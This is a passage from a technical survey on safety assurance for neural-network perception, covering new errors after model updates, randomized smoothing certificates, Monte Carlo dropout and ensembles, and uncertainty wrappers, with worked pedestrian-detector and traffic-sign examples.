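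Robustness can also get worse on individual images while the average improves. Angioni and colleagues counted the images on which no attack succeeded against the old model but at least one succeeded against the new one. When the new model was more robust on average, these made up roughly 2% to 6% of the test images. A report that the old model withstood attacks on a particular image therefore can't safely be reused for the new model.

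To find new errors, developers have to compare both networks' outputs on each test image. The file on the base network should therefore include its output for every test image, or at least a working copy of the network. Testing only the images where the network is uncertain would miss some new errors. Yan and colleagues found that new errors tend to occur on more uncertain images, but the uncertainty estimates did not clearly separate them from the rest.

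A list of new errors also lets developers trace each one to the requirement it affects. Classifying an empty road as a pedestrian may cause needless braking, while missing a pedestrian may cause a collision. Developers could therefore reject an update that fixes a hundred false detections but misses ten pedestrians the old model detected.

### Training methods that reduce new errors

Yan and colleagues found that networks retrained from the old weights still made new errors. They instead added a term to the loss, called *focal distillation*, that penalizes differences between the outputs of the old and new networks. The penalty applies to all training images but is heavier on those the old network classified correctly, so that the new network is less likely to copy the old mistakes.

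When the same architecture was trained twice, the penalty reduced new errors from 6.4% to 2.4% of the images, while total error rose slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. With a weight of 1 on all images, an extra weight of 5 on the correctly classified ones gave the best result. An extra weight of 20 gave 6.9% new errors, more than with no penalty. Groups of 16 networks that averaged their outputs had only 1.7% new errors, but running 16 networks on every image often takes too much computation.

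Ricci and colleagues designed a method for adding classes. During training, it artificially raises the scores of the new classes, which forces the network to separate the old ones more clearly. The network also learns from the old network and a separately trained new one. On ImageNet, one version reduced new errors from 9.2% to 6.1% with almost no change in overall error.

A method that protects a robust network's accuracy on ordinary images can greatly reduce its robustness. Angioni and colleagues applied the focal distillation penalty to ordinary images in ten model updates. New errors on ordinary images fell by 1.6 percentage points on average, but new failures under attack rose by 11 points. In one update, the share of images on which an attack succeeded rose from 41% to 84%. Their own method, which also applies the penalty to adversarial examples, reduced new errors by 1.0 point and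 new failures under attack by only 0.2 points.

Developers can also set a limit on new errors in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for a model that gains the option of declining to answer. The method leaves the model's answers unchanged and sets the threshold for declining according to how many previously correct answers would be lost on a separate set of images. The same review of earlier work describes methods that keep the old model's predictions available and choose between the old and new predictions for each input. A limit on new errors is easier to trace to a safety requirement than a weight in a loss function, because an assessor can check it by counting those errors.

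None of these methods eliminated new errors in the experiments above. They reduce the number of failures that developers must examine, but developers still have to run the comparison.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. *Randomized smoothing* does give one, for a new classifier built from the old. For each image x, it adds random Gaussian noise many times, runs the base classifier f on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class:

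g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c most often

The noise has a mean of zero, and its standard deviation σ is the same for every color value. Let pA be the probability that f returns the most frequent class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to x smaller than the following distance can alter the smoothed answer:

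R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the *certified radius*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. Shifting the image by a distance r also shifts its noisy copies. The probability of the leading class can then fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the probability of the runner-up can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. These two bounds are equal when r = R. In the example, both bounds reach 50% at a distance of 0.64, and below that distance the leading class must remain the most probable.

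The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. On a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every color value by one step out of 255 gives a distance of about 1.5, which is well outside the radius of 0.64. This certificate therefore could not replace the pedestrian detector's proof about brightness.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from samples. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give "pedestrian". The developers can then be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius to roughly 0.55. If the samples show no clear winner, the classifier can decline to answer. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the record needs to include the noise level, the number of samples and the confidence level.

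A larger σ increases the radius directly, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 lowered pA to 0.75 and raised pB to 0.25, the radius would be about 0.67, hardly more than before. Heavy noise can also hide a small or distant pedestrian completely. Xu and colleagues report that randomized smoothing also affects classes unevenly.

### Retraining on noise or adding a denoiser

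Ordinary classifiers often do badly on very noisy images, so smoothing them without further changes gives poor results. Developers can retrain the classifier on noisy images, which changes its weights. In *denoised smoothing*, they leave the classifier unchanged and place a denoiser in front of it, usually another neural network trained to remove the noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer of f(D(x + noise)), where f is the original classifier, D is the denoiser and x is the image.

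The certificate covers both designs because the proof does not depend on what happens between the noisy image and the answer. A poor denoiser gives a low pA and a small radius, but it does not invalidate the certificate.

The following invented example shows the result for one clean image of a distant pedestrian. It uses a noise level of σ = 0.5, two classes, and exact probabilities.

| Classifier | Noisy copies classed as "pedestrian" | Answer | Certified radius |
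|---|---|---|---|
| Base network without smoothing | Not applicable | Pedestrian | None |
| Base network with smoothing | 45% | Empty road | 0.06 |
| Network retrained on noise, with smoothing | 90% | Pedestrian | 0.64 |
| Base network with denoiser and smoothing | 80% | Pedestrian | 0.42 |

The first two rows use the same weights but give different answers. Smoothing alone caused a new error, so a comparison of weight files would show no change. The wrong answer in the second row also has a certificate, which guarantees that small disturbances will not change the answer, whether or not it is correct.

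The denoiser can cause new errors. It might remove a distant pedestrian along with the noise, or add detail that was not in the scene. The classifier's old test results do not cover these errors, because those tests used camera images and the classifier now receives denoised ones.

### Which artifacts survive

The table compares the three changes, assuming that adversarial training keeps the same architecture.

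| Artifact | Adversarial training | Retraining on noise, then smoothing | Denoiser and smoothing, weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements and hazard analysis | Survive, with a review of hazards linked to weaker classes | Survive, with a review of slow or missing answers | Survive, with a review of slow or missing answers and denoiser faults |
| Records and label audits for the original images | Survive | Survive | Survive |
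| Records of added training data | New record of attack type and limit | New record of noise levels | New record of the denoiser's training data |
| Training log and reasons for choosing the model | Regenerate | Regenerate | Survive for the classifier; the denoiser needs its own |
| Proofs computed from the weights | Regenerate | Regenerate | Remain true of the classifier alone, not of the whole |
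| Accuracy, class results and calibration | Regenerate | Regenerate | Regenerate |
| Timing tests | Usually survive | Regenerate, because each answer needs many runs | Regenerate, because each answer needs many runs of two networks |
| Braking trials and other system tests | Repeat where they depend on the classifier's answers | Repeat, including for delays | Repeat, including for delays |

Adding a denoiser preserves the most documentation, but some of it becomes less useful. For example, an old proof might show that the base network outputs "pedestrian" for every image within a small region around a test photograph. The proof still holds, but the denoised image may lie outside that region. To use the proof for the whole classifier, the developers would have to show that the denoiser's output always stays inside the region.

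Because the weight file stays the same, the version record for the modified network also needs the denoiser's version, the noise level, the number of samples and the rule for declining to answer.

The experiments on robust training and model updates count wrong answers, not the proofs, test reports or traces that a change invalidates, so they measure lost safety evidence only indirectly. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and lists outdated evidence among the difficulties of auditing, since a change to the deployed model can make earlier results less representative. It does not estimate how large the problem is. A direct study could take a complete safety case, retrain the network, and record which artifacts still hold and how much work it takes to replace the others.

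### Whether robust networks are easier to verify

Robust training can also make it possible to obtain evidence that could not exist for the base network. When Xu and colleagues attacked their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255, it misclassified every test image. Each image therefore had a counterexample, so no proof could show that the network classifies it correctly under all such changes. After adversarial training, the attack failed on about 44% of the images. A proof is worth attempting for those images, although they may still have counterexamples that the attack did not find.

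Training can also make verification easier. In many networks, a verification program has to consider two cases for every internal unit that a disturbance could switch on or off. If training makes the internal values less sensitive to disturbances, fewer units can switch, so the program has fewer cases to check. Even so, Mohseni and colleagues consider complete verification infeasible for images across a whole operational design domain.

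Shah and colleagues provide some evidence that models that resist attacks better also have stronger guarantees. For 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, they calculated a guaranteed lower bound on the average disturbance needed to change the model's answer. Models that did better against attacks tended to have higher bounds, with a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 means identical order. The correlation rose to 0.87 after they adjusted one setting using the models' ordinary accuracy. The bounds rely on computer-generated images being similar to real ones. They are also averages, and two of five ImageNet models scored zero, to three decimal places, for at least one class.

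Smoothing certifies a classifier using only its predictions, so developers do not need to analyze its internal units. They must recompute the certificates when the classifier changes, although incremental methods can save some of that work.

The argument for retraining is strongest when a safety requirement concerns small disturbances and the base network fails it. Retraining then loses no valid evidence for that requirement and may produce the first. The argument is weaker for the pedestrian detector, whose base network already had a brightness proof. A robust version might allow a faster proof over a wider range of brightness, but its developers would still have to recount missed pedestrians on ordinary images, where robust training tends to do the most harm.

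## Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and other changes that make a network report uncertainty

Developers can use the highest class probability that most image classifiers already output as an uncertainty estimate, but Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that these probabilities tend to be too high. On images far from the training data, many common networks can be almost 100% confident and wrong. Developers who do not want to rely on a wrapper can get better estimates by changing the network or the way it computes an answer.

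*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the image itself. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, shows a photograph in which a helicopter covers one pixel out of 12 million. More training data would hardly help there. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, for example because few training images showed pedestrians in snow.

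### How the methods work

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off before use. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on, runs the network T times on the same input x and averages the probabilities for each class c:

p(c | x) ≈ (1/T) × [p(c | x, W₁) + … + p(c | x, W_T)]

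W₁ to W_T are the stored weights with a different random set of units switched off on each pass. The more the outputs differ between passes, the higher the uncertainty. The experiments in *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) used 20 passes. If the base network was trained with dropout, its weight file can stay the same. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) tested a variant for object detectors that randomly skips whole blocks of layers.

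A *deep ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks that have the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that five networks are common and that adding more helps little. Separately trained networks tend to arrive at different solutions, so they disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than repeated passes through a single network with dropout do. Ensembles that use fewer computing resources share most of their weights, but in one popular design, BatchEnsemble, the members behave almost identically.

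Developers can also train a network to output a distribution. For a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the network can output a mean and a variance. For classes, an *evidential* network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities are. Parameters of 8, 1 and 1 give the first class the same average probability as parameters of 80, 10 and 10, which is 80%, but the larger parameters represent less uncertainty about that probability. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that evidential networks with different epistemic uncertainty can reach the same training loss, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are right.

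*Distance-aware* layers raise the uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data. One design, SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain far from its examples. It also constrains the earlier layers so that very different images stay far apart inside the network. SNGP needs only one pass through the network per input, but developers have to train the network with these changes in place.

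The *last-layer Laplace approximation* works on a network that is already trained. It replaces each fixed weight in the last layer with a bell curve centered on the trained value:

w ~ N(w*, H⁻¹)

Here w* denotes the trained weights and H the curvature of the training loss around them. If a small change to a weight raises the loss sharply, the data determine that weight well and its curve is narrow. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The program then averages the predictions over these curves, by sampling or with a formula. The method ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers.

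| Method | Architecture | Weights | Inference procedure | Output type | Evidence to regenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Unchanged if it already has dropout layers | Unchanged if trained with dropout, otherwise retrained | Many random passes, averaged | Averaged class probabilities and a measure of disagreement | Test results, timing, proofs about the output |
| Deep ensemble | Several copies of the original | Base weights can stay as one member; the others are new | One pass per member, averaged | Averaged class probabilities and a measure of disagreement | Test results, timing, memory use, proofs; training records for each new member |
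| Output that predicts a distribution | New last layer | Retrained | One pass | Mean and variance, or Dirichlet parameters | Training records, test results, proofs, interface tests |
| Distance-aware layer | New last layer, constraints on the others | Retrained | One pass with an extra calculation | Class probabilities that depend on distance from the training data | Training records, test results, timing, proofs |
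| Last-layer Laplace | Unchanged | Trained values unchanged, with a distribution added around the last layer | One pass, then sampling or a formula | Class probabilities adjusted for uncertainty | Test results, timing, proofs; a record of the data used to fit the distribution |

All five methods also need tests of the uncertainty estimates themselves, and the hazard review that any new output calls for.

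A method's name is a poor guide to what it changes. *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (Sultana, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an "Epistemic Wrapper" that replaces a network's weights with intervals. The wrapper raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 72% to 91%, so it changed many of the network's answers. An auditor should treat the wrapped network as a modified network.

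### An average that changes the answer

Suppose a base network correctly classifies a test image as a pedestrian, and the developers then switch on Monte Carlo dropout with five passes. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, dropout off | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pass 1 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pass 2 | **0.55** | 0.10 | 0.35 |
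| Pass 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.70** |
| Pass 4 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pass 5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.75** |
| Average of the five passes | 0.38 | 0.10 | **0.52** |

The modified network outputs "empty road", a new error even though the weight file is the same. The base network's passing test result on this image therefore no longer applies. "Pedestrian" scored highest in three of the five forward passes, so a majority vote would have given the right answer. The rule for combining forward passes therefore belongs in the version record.

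The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. *Entropy* measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 1.10 when three classes are equally likely. The base network's probabilities and the five-pass average both have an entropy of about 0.94, so a limit on entropy would not distinguish them. The entropies of the individual passes average only 0.87. The difference of 0.07 between the entropy of the average and this figure measures how much the probabilities vary between passes, and would be zero if they were all the same. Researchers often use this difference, called *mutual information*, to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

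As with retraining, an unchanged accuracy score can hide such errors. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021), an ordinary network and one with Monte Carlo dropout both classified 82% of the images correctly, though not necessarily the same ones.

### Random seeds and running time

Because the passes are random, the same image can get different answers on different runs. In the example, using only passes 1, 2 and 4 would have given "pedestrian", while any other three of the five would have given "empty road". More passes reduce the problem but don't remove it. The pedestrian probability in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.19 between passes, so an average of 20 passes would still have a standard error of about 0.04. An image close to the decision threshold could therefore pass a test on one run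 and fail the same test on another.

A fixed random seed makes a test repeatable. But if the random number generator keeps running from one image to the next, the network's output for an image depends on how many images came before it. Developers can reset the seed for every image or store a fixed set of dropout patterns, an approach that Gillis and Trappenberg's survey lists as Masksembles. The test results then apply only to that seed or those patterns, and a new seed requires new tests. The record should also give the number of passes and the dropout rate.

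Cima and colleagues assume that a certified model is deterministic, so rerunning it on the same input would not show how uncertain it is. They suggest measuring how the output varies across successive video frames, noisy copies of the input or the members of an ensemble. An ensemble is easier to audit than random dropout because each member gives the same answer every time it runs on the same input, apart from small rounding differences.

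If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, 20 passes in sequence take 400, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 meters farther before the result is ready. Running the passes in parallel reduces the delay but needs more memory and computing power. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long to run as a single model with Monte Carlo dropout.

### Proofs about random and averaged networks

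A proof about the base network does not by itself cover an average that includes other networks. Developers can sometimes prove a property of an ensemble by proving it for each member. If every member gives "pedestrian" a higher probability than any other class for every image in a region, the average must too, because the average of positive differences is positive. If the proof fails for one member, the average may still be right, but developers have to analyze all the members together as one larger network to prove it.

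This approach does not scale to Monte Carlo dropout. A network with 100 units that dropout can switch off has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than 10³⁰, and real networks have far more units. If the developers limited dropout to a small stored set of patterns, they could verify each version as if it were a member of an ensemble.

Otherwise they can try to prove a minimum probability that the network is safe. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) did this for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. Standard exact tools translate a network into linear constraints, which works because the weights are fixed numbers. When the weights are unknown too, multiplying them across layers produces polynomial terms that these tools cannot handle directly. Batten and colleagues instead searched for sets of weights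 that are safe for every input in a given region. If those sets have a total probability of 95%, a randomly drawn network has at least a 95% chance of being safe across that region. Their bounds on small-image benchmarks were up to 40% tighter than earlier ones.

The developers would still have to justify the other 5%. The bound also applies to a single random draw, while the deployed system averages several. In the pedestrian example, two confident wrong passes outweighed three correct ones.

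### Requirements for an uncertainty value

Requirements on a base network usually concern its predictions, such as the share of pedestrians it must detect. They don't specify how much uncertainty is too much or what the car should do about it. Willers and colleagues propose requiring the network to either detect every relevant object or give a low confidence value, so that the rest of the system can manage the situation safely.

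*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) treats an uncertainty estimate as a fault detector. Developers first list specific faults, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car. For each fault, they then set a threshold on the uncertainty and measure on a test set what share of cases the threshold catches. This share is the *diagnostic coverage*, a term from the car safety standard ISO 26262. Developers can measure it because test images have labels that show whether an answer was wrong. They don't have to check whether an uncertainty of, say, 0.3 is correct. That would be difficult because, as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* notes, there are no true uncertainty values to compare with.

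Two related measures, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests could help define requirements, count all the inputs. The *remaining error rate* is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong with confidence, and the *remaining accuracy rate* is the share that it gets right with confidence. Here is an invented test on 10,000 images:

| | Confident | Flagged as uncertain | Total |
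|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,040 | 360 | 9,400 |
| Wrong | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The diagnostic coverage is 540 out of 600, or 90%. The remaining error rate is 0.6% and the remaining accuracy rate is 90.4%. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

These measures assume that the system has a safe response to a flagged answer. Braking to a standstill may work on a quiet street, but Cima and colleagues point out that it may not be the safest choice on a highway or a runway. A further problem is that an object detector normally scores only the boxes it draws, so a pedestrian it misses completely gets no score. An uncertainty requirement on its detections would not cover that fault, and the developers would need another way to catch it.

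Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements or how to choose their target values. A trace from "remaining error rate below 1%" to a hazard therefore also needs to record the reason for choosing 1%.

### How well the estimates work

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on three image datasets. Deep ensembles and a method that trains the network to output its own confidence did best. Henne and colleagues found that both could greatly reduce the remaining error with only a moderate loss of performance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that some of the methods kept the remaining error rate below 0.1% on German traffic signs, with a remaining accuracy rate above 80%. Such a system could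 need a fallback for up to a fifth of the signs.

Other experiments compared Monte Carlo dropout with ensembles. *DADEE* (2024) used uncertainty estimates to steer a simulated robot away from unsafe states. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weighted the errors of driving models by uncertainty and checked how well the weighted errors predicted the models' driving scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used networks to predict the results of crash simulations for a bumper beam.

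| Experiment and measure | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: error rate at the strictest setting (24.2% without uncertainty estimates) | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Driving: correlation with driving score | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Crash: average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Crash: average width of the uncertainty band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |

The ensemble did better in the first three rows, but in the crash test its narrower bands contained the true result less than half as often as they should have, while the dropout bands reached full coverage. A team that chose the ensemble for its accuracy would therefore have had the worse uncertainty estimates in that test. The ensemble there had ten members and took ten times as much computation to train.

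An uncertainty estimate that works on ordinary test images can fail when conditions change, which is when it matters most to a safety case. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from earlier benchmarks that ensembles perform best as image quality falls. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) supports this with brain scans from 271 cases, artificially blurred or made unevenly bright. Disagreement among three networks rose by about 31% under severe blur and 23% under severe uneven brightness, while a single network's confidence barely changed. Disagreement was useful for detecting degraded scans, but it was slightly worse at locating errors within them than within normal scans.

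The results for driving are less encouraging. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested both methods on nuScenes, a set of crowded street scenes in which the network has to locate objects in three dimensions. Both produced mainly overconfident estimates, partly because the boxes from different passes were hard to match. More passes took longer and did not help. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applied 19 kinds of image corruption to driving scenes. Ensembles often had better-calibrated probabilities, but networks that combine specialized subnetworks were better at flagging their wrong answers.

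The ranking of methods also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10 images that about fifty people each had labeled. The labels showed how ambiguous each image was, and therefore how much of a network's error was avoidable. They ranked the methods by how well they identified avoidable error and, separately, by how well they recognized images from other datasets. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 for datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for very different ones. A supplier's report that a method recognizes unfamiliar images is therefore poor evidence that it catches mistakes on familiar ones.

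*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites work in which the last-layer Laplace approximation had calibration competitive with that of deep ensembles while adding negligible overhead. For recognizing unfamiliar inputs, however, Gillis and Trappenberg rate it no better or hardly better than the network's ordinary probabilities.

Even in a good ensemble, the networks learn from the same data, so if no training image shows a person in a wheelchair, all five may give the same wrong answer. Developers need tests for such cases and cannot treat agreement as proof that an answer is right.

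### When the estimates justify the lost evidence

Uncertainty estimates can provide evidence that is unavailable from the base network. Suppose a requirement allows confident errors on at most 1% of images. A base network fails if it errs on 6% and never flags an answer. The network in the invented test meets the limit, with a remaining error rate of 0.6%. Its developers would have to repeat the accuracy tests, but they would gain measured evidence for a requirement that previously had none. Willers and colleagues mention other uses of the estimates in a safety argument, such as giving more weight to other sensors, starting an emergency maneuver and handing control to the driver.

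As with retraining for robustness, the trade is less attractive when the base network already meets its requirements. In that case, developers can keep the base network's answer and use the extra passes or ensemble members only to measure disagreement. In the example with five passes, the answer would stay "pedestrian" and the disagreement of 0.07 could trigger a warning. The old accuracy results and proofs would still apply to the class the system outputs. They would need new evidence for the warning threshold, the added running time and the car's response to warnings, including the 360 in the invented test that concern correct answers.

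## Uncertainty wrappers and conformal prediction around an unchanged network

Developers who want to keep the base network's answers can compute the uncertainty in a separate component. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the *uncertainty wrapper*, which uses the conditions at the time, such as rain or darkness, to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. *Conformal prediction* instead adds a margin to each answer, so that the result contains the truth with a chosen probability. *Temperature scaling* adjusts the confidence that the network already outputs. Each method leaves the weights unchanged but needs a *calibration set*, labeled examples that the developers kept out of training and use to measure how often the network is wrong.

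### How the wrapper reaches its estimate

A network that recognizes German traffic signs can be wrong for several reasons. *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (2021) divides them into three types:

- *Model fit*: the network makes some errors even on good images, for example because it had too few training examples.
- *Input quality*: rain, backlight or a dirty lens makes the sign harder to recognize.
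- *Scope compliance*: the car may be outside the conditions that the developers intended, such as in a country with different signs.

For each image, the wrapper works through these steps:

1. It reads the car's position from GPS and estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope.
2. It reads other conditions, such as the amount of rain from a rain sensor.
3. It uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about these conditions, to assign the image to a group of similar cases.
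4. It looks up an upper bound on the network's error rate in that group.
5. It combines this bound with the probability from step 1.

The wrapper leaves the network's answer unchanged and attaches the resulting uncertainty to it. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a network recognizing a 50 km/h speed limit. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the uncertainty is below 0.2% in dry weather in Germany and below 1.7% in rain of 7 millimeters per hour. In New York, the bound is 100%. As Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, this means that nobody knows whether the answer is right, not that it is wrong.

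### The upper bound in each leaf

To build the tree, the developers run the base network on labeled images and record the conditions for each image and whether the network's answer was right. An algorithm finds the question, such as whether it is dark, that best separates errors from correct answers. It splits the images by that question and repeats the search within each group. The final groups are the tree's *leaves*.

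The error rates from this step are unreliable because the algorithm chose the groups to fit these images. The developers therefore count the errors again on a calibration set. This set must represent the intended scope and must not contain images used to build the tree (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022, *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*).

Here is an invented tree for the pedestrian detector. Every calibration image contains a pedestrian, and an error is an image where the detector misses the pedestrian.

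| Leaf | Calibration images | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, no rain | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Daylight, rain | 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Dark, no rain | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Dark, rain | 1,000 | 50 | 6.3% |

For the first leaf, suppose the true error rate is u. The probability of no errors in 1,000 independent images is then (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

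u = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true error rate were higher than 0.3%, the chance of seeing no errors would have been less than 5%. The third leaf also has no errors, but it has only 100 images, so its bound is higher than that of the rainy daylight leaf, which has five errors. More night images could lower the third leaf's bound.

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so in a tree with 20 leaves, at least one bound may well be too low. A confidence level of 99.99% makes this rare, but a leaf then needs about 4,600 images with no errors to reach a bound of 0.2%.

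A cautious way to combine the two estimates is to assume that any answer outside the intended scope could be wrong. If s is the probability of being outside the scope and q is the bound from the leaf, then:

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

With s = 1% and q = 0.3%, the uncertainty is about 1.3%. With s = 100%, it is 100%, as in New York. If s and q are both 95% bounds, the result holds with only 90% confidence, because either could be too low.

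### Following a bound back to its data

Suppose a safety requirement allows the car to rely on its camera alone only when the uncertainty is below 0.5%. An auditor can check why it did so on a particular dry afternoon without interpreting the network's weights. The car's log shows an uncertainty of 0.4%, which combines a 0.1% probability of being outside the scope with 0.3% from the leaf for daylight without rain. The record for that leaf lists 1,000 images and no errors, so the auditor can recalculate the 0.3% by hand. The auditor can then open the images to check their labels, the weather and whether they come from different streets and days. The record should also identify the network version that produced the answers, so that the auditor can run it again and confirm that it is the version in the car.

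The record should also explain why the tree uses these factors. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) suggests a way to derive them, using a car that parks itself as the example. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect an obstacle, and works back to conditions that contribute to it, such as fog, rain and poor light. It then gives each condition measurable limits and links it to the safety case through a probability model.

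They also use decision trees to refine the limits from simulations. At low sun angles, one learned rule puts the car outside its operational design domain only when its lights are brighter than about 60 lux. That looks odd, and an engineer reading the rule can question it.

A tree's uncertainty estimate can also jump suddenly. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who moves from 14.9 to 15.1 meters away and crosses into a leaf with a very different uncertainty. They tested five smoother alternatives on simulated city scenes. All five reduced the jumps but were harder to interpret and took more computation. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising for the overall accuracy of the estimates.

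Another alternative lets an image belong partly to several leaves. If such a tree is eight levels deep, a single estimate can depend on up to 256 leaves, and the auditor would have to check the calibration images for all of them. A plain tree may therefore be the better choice for a safety case, despite the jumps.

### Comparisons with estimates from inside the network

In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared both methods with an estimate built into the network. For single answers, the wrapper's estimates best matched the actual error rates. For sets of possible answers, a combination of the wrapper and conformal prediction adapted best to easy and difficult cases. Gerber and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of wrappers with deep ensembles, which found wrappers especially useful under difficult conditions such as limited training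 data. Fraunhofer IESE researchers developed the wrapper and carried out both comparisons, so an independent test would be valuable.

A car usually sees a sign in many successive images. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to such series in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They took 1,307 series from a German traffic-sign dataset and added nine kinds of image defect, including rain, haze and motion blur. They trained on 522 series, calibrated on 392 and tested on 392. Combining the answers within a series improved accuracy, and taking account of factors such as how often the answers agreed improved the wrapper's uncertainty estimates.

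Multiplying the uncertainties would be simpler, but it is correct only if the errors are independent. Two images with an uncertainty of 10% each would give a combined uncertainty of 1%, even if the same dirty lens affected both.

The same problem can affect the calibration set. Groß and colleagues placed each series in 28 settings and kept ten images from each version, which gave about 110,000 calibration images of at most 392 physical signs. If a leaf contained all these images and no errors, treating them as 110,000 independent cases would give a 95% bound of 0.003%, while treating them as 392 would give 0.8%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many separate signs, streets or patients a leaf covers, as well as how many images.

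### A medical wrapper for blood cells

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the method to flow cytometry, which uses lasers to measure individual blood cells. They had samples from 100 healthy donors, with roughly 65,000 measurements per sample, and used 33 samples for training, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing. Four small networks each predicted whether a measurement belonged to a particular cell type, and each had its own wrapper with a 99% confidence level.

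Instead of rain and darkness, the trees used factors such as the brightness of the chemical markers on a cell and how many similar cells the sample contained. The team scored each wrapper by the average squared difference between its stated probability and the actual outcome, where 0 is perfect. They also measured overconfidence, the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate. These are three of the results for natural killer cells, a type of immune cell:

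| Wrapper | Overall score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: marker brightness only | 0.00511 | 0.00014 |
| More factors, one tree | 0.00438 | 0.00010 |
| More factors, separate trees for "yes" and "no" answers | 0.00429 | 0.00024 |

The third wrapper has the best overall score but is the most overconfident. For a safety requirement, the second is probably better, because underestimating the error rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

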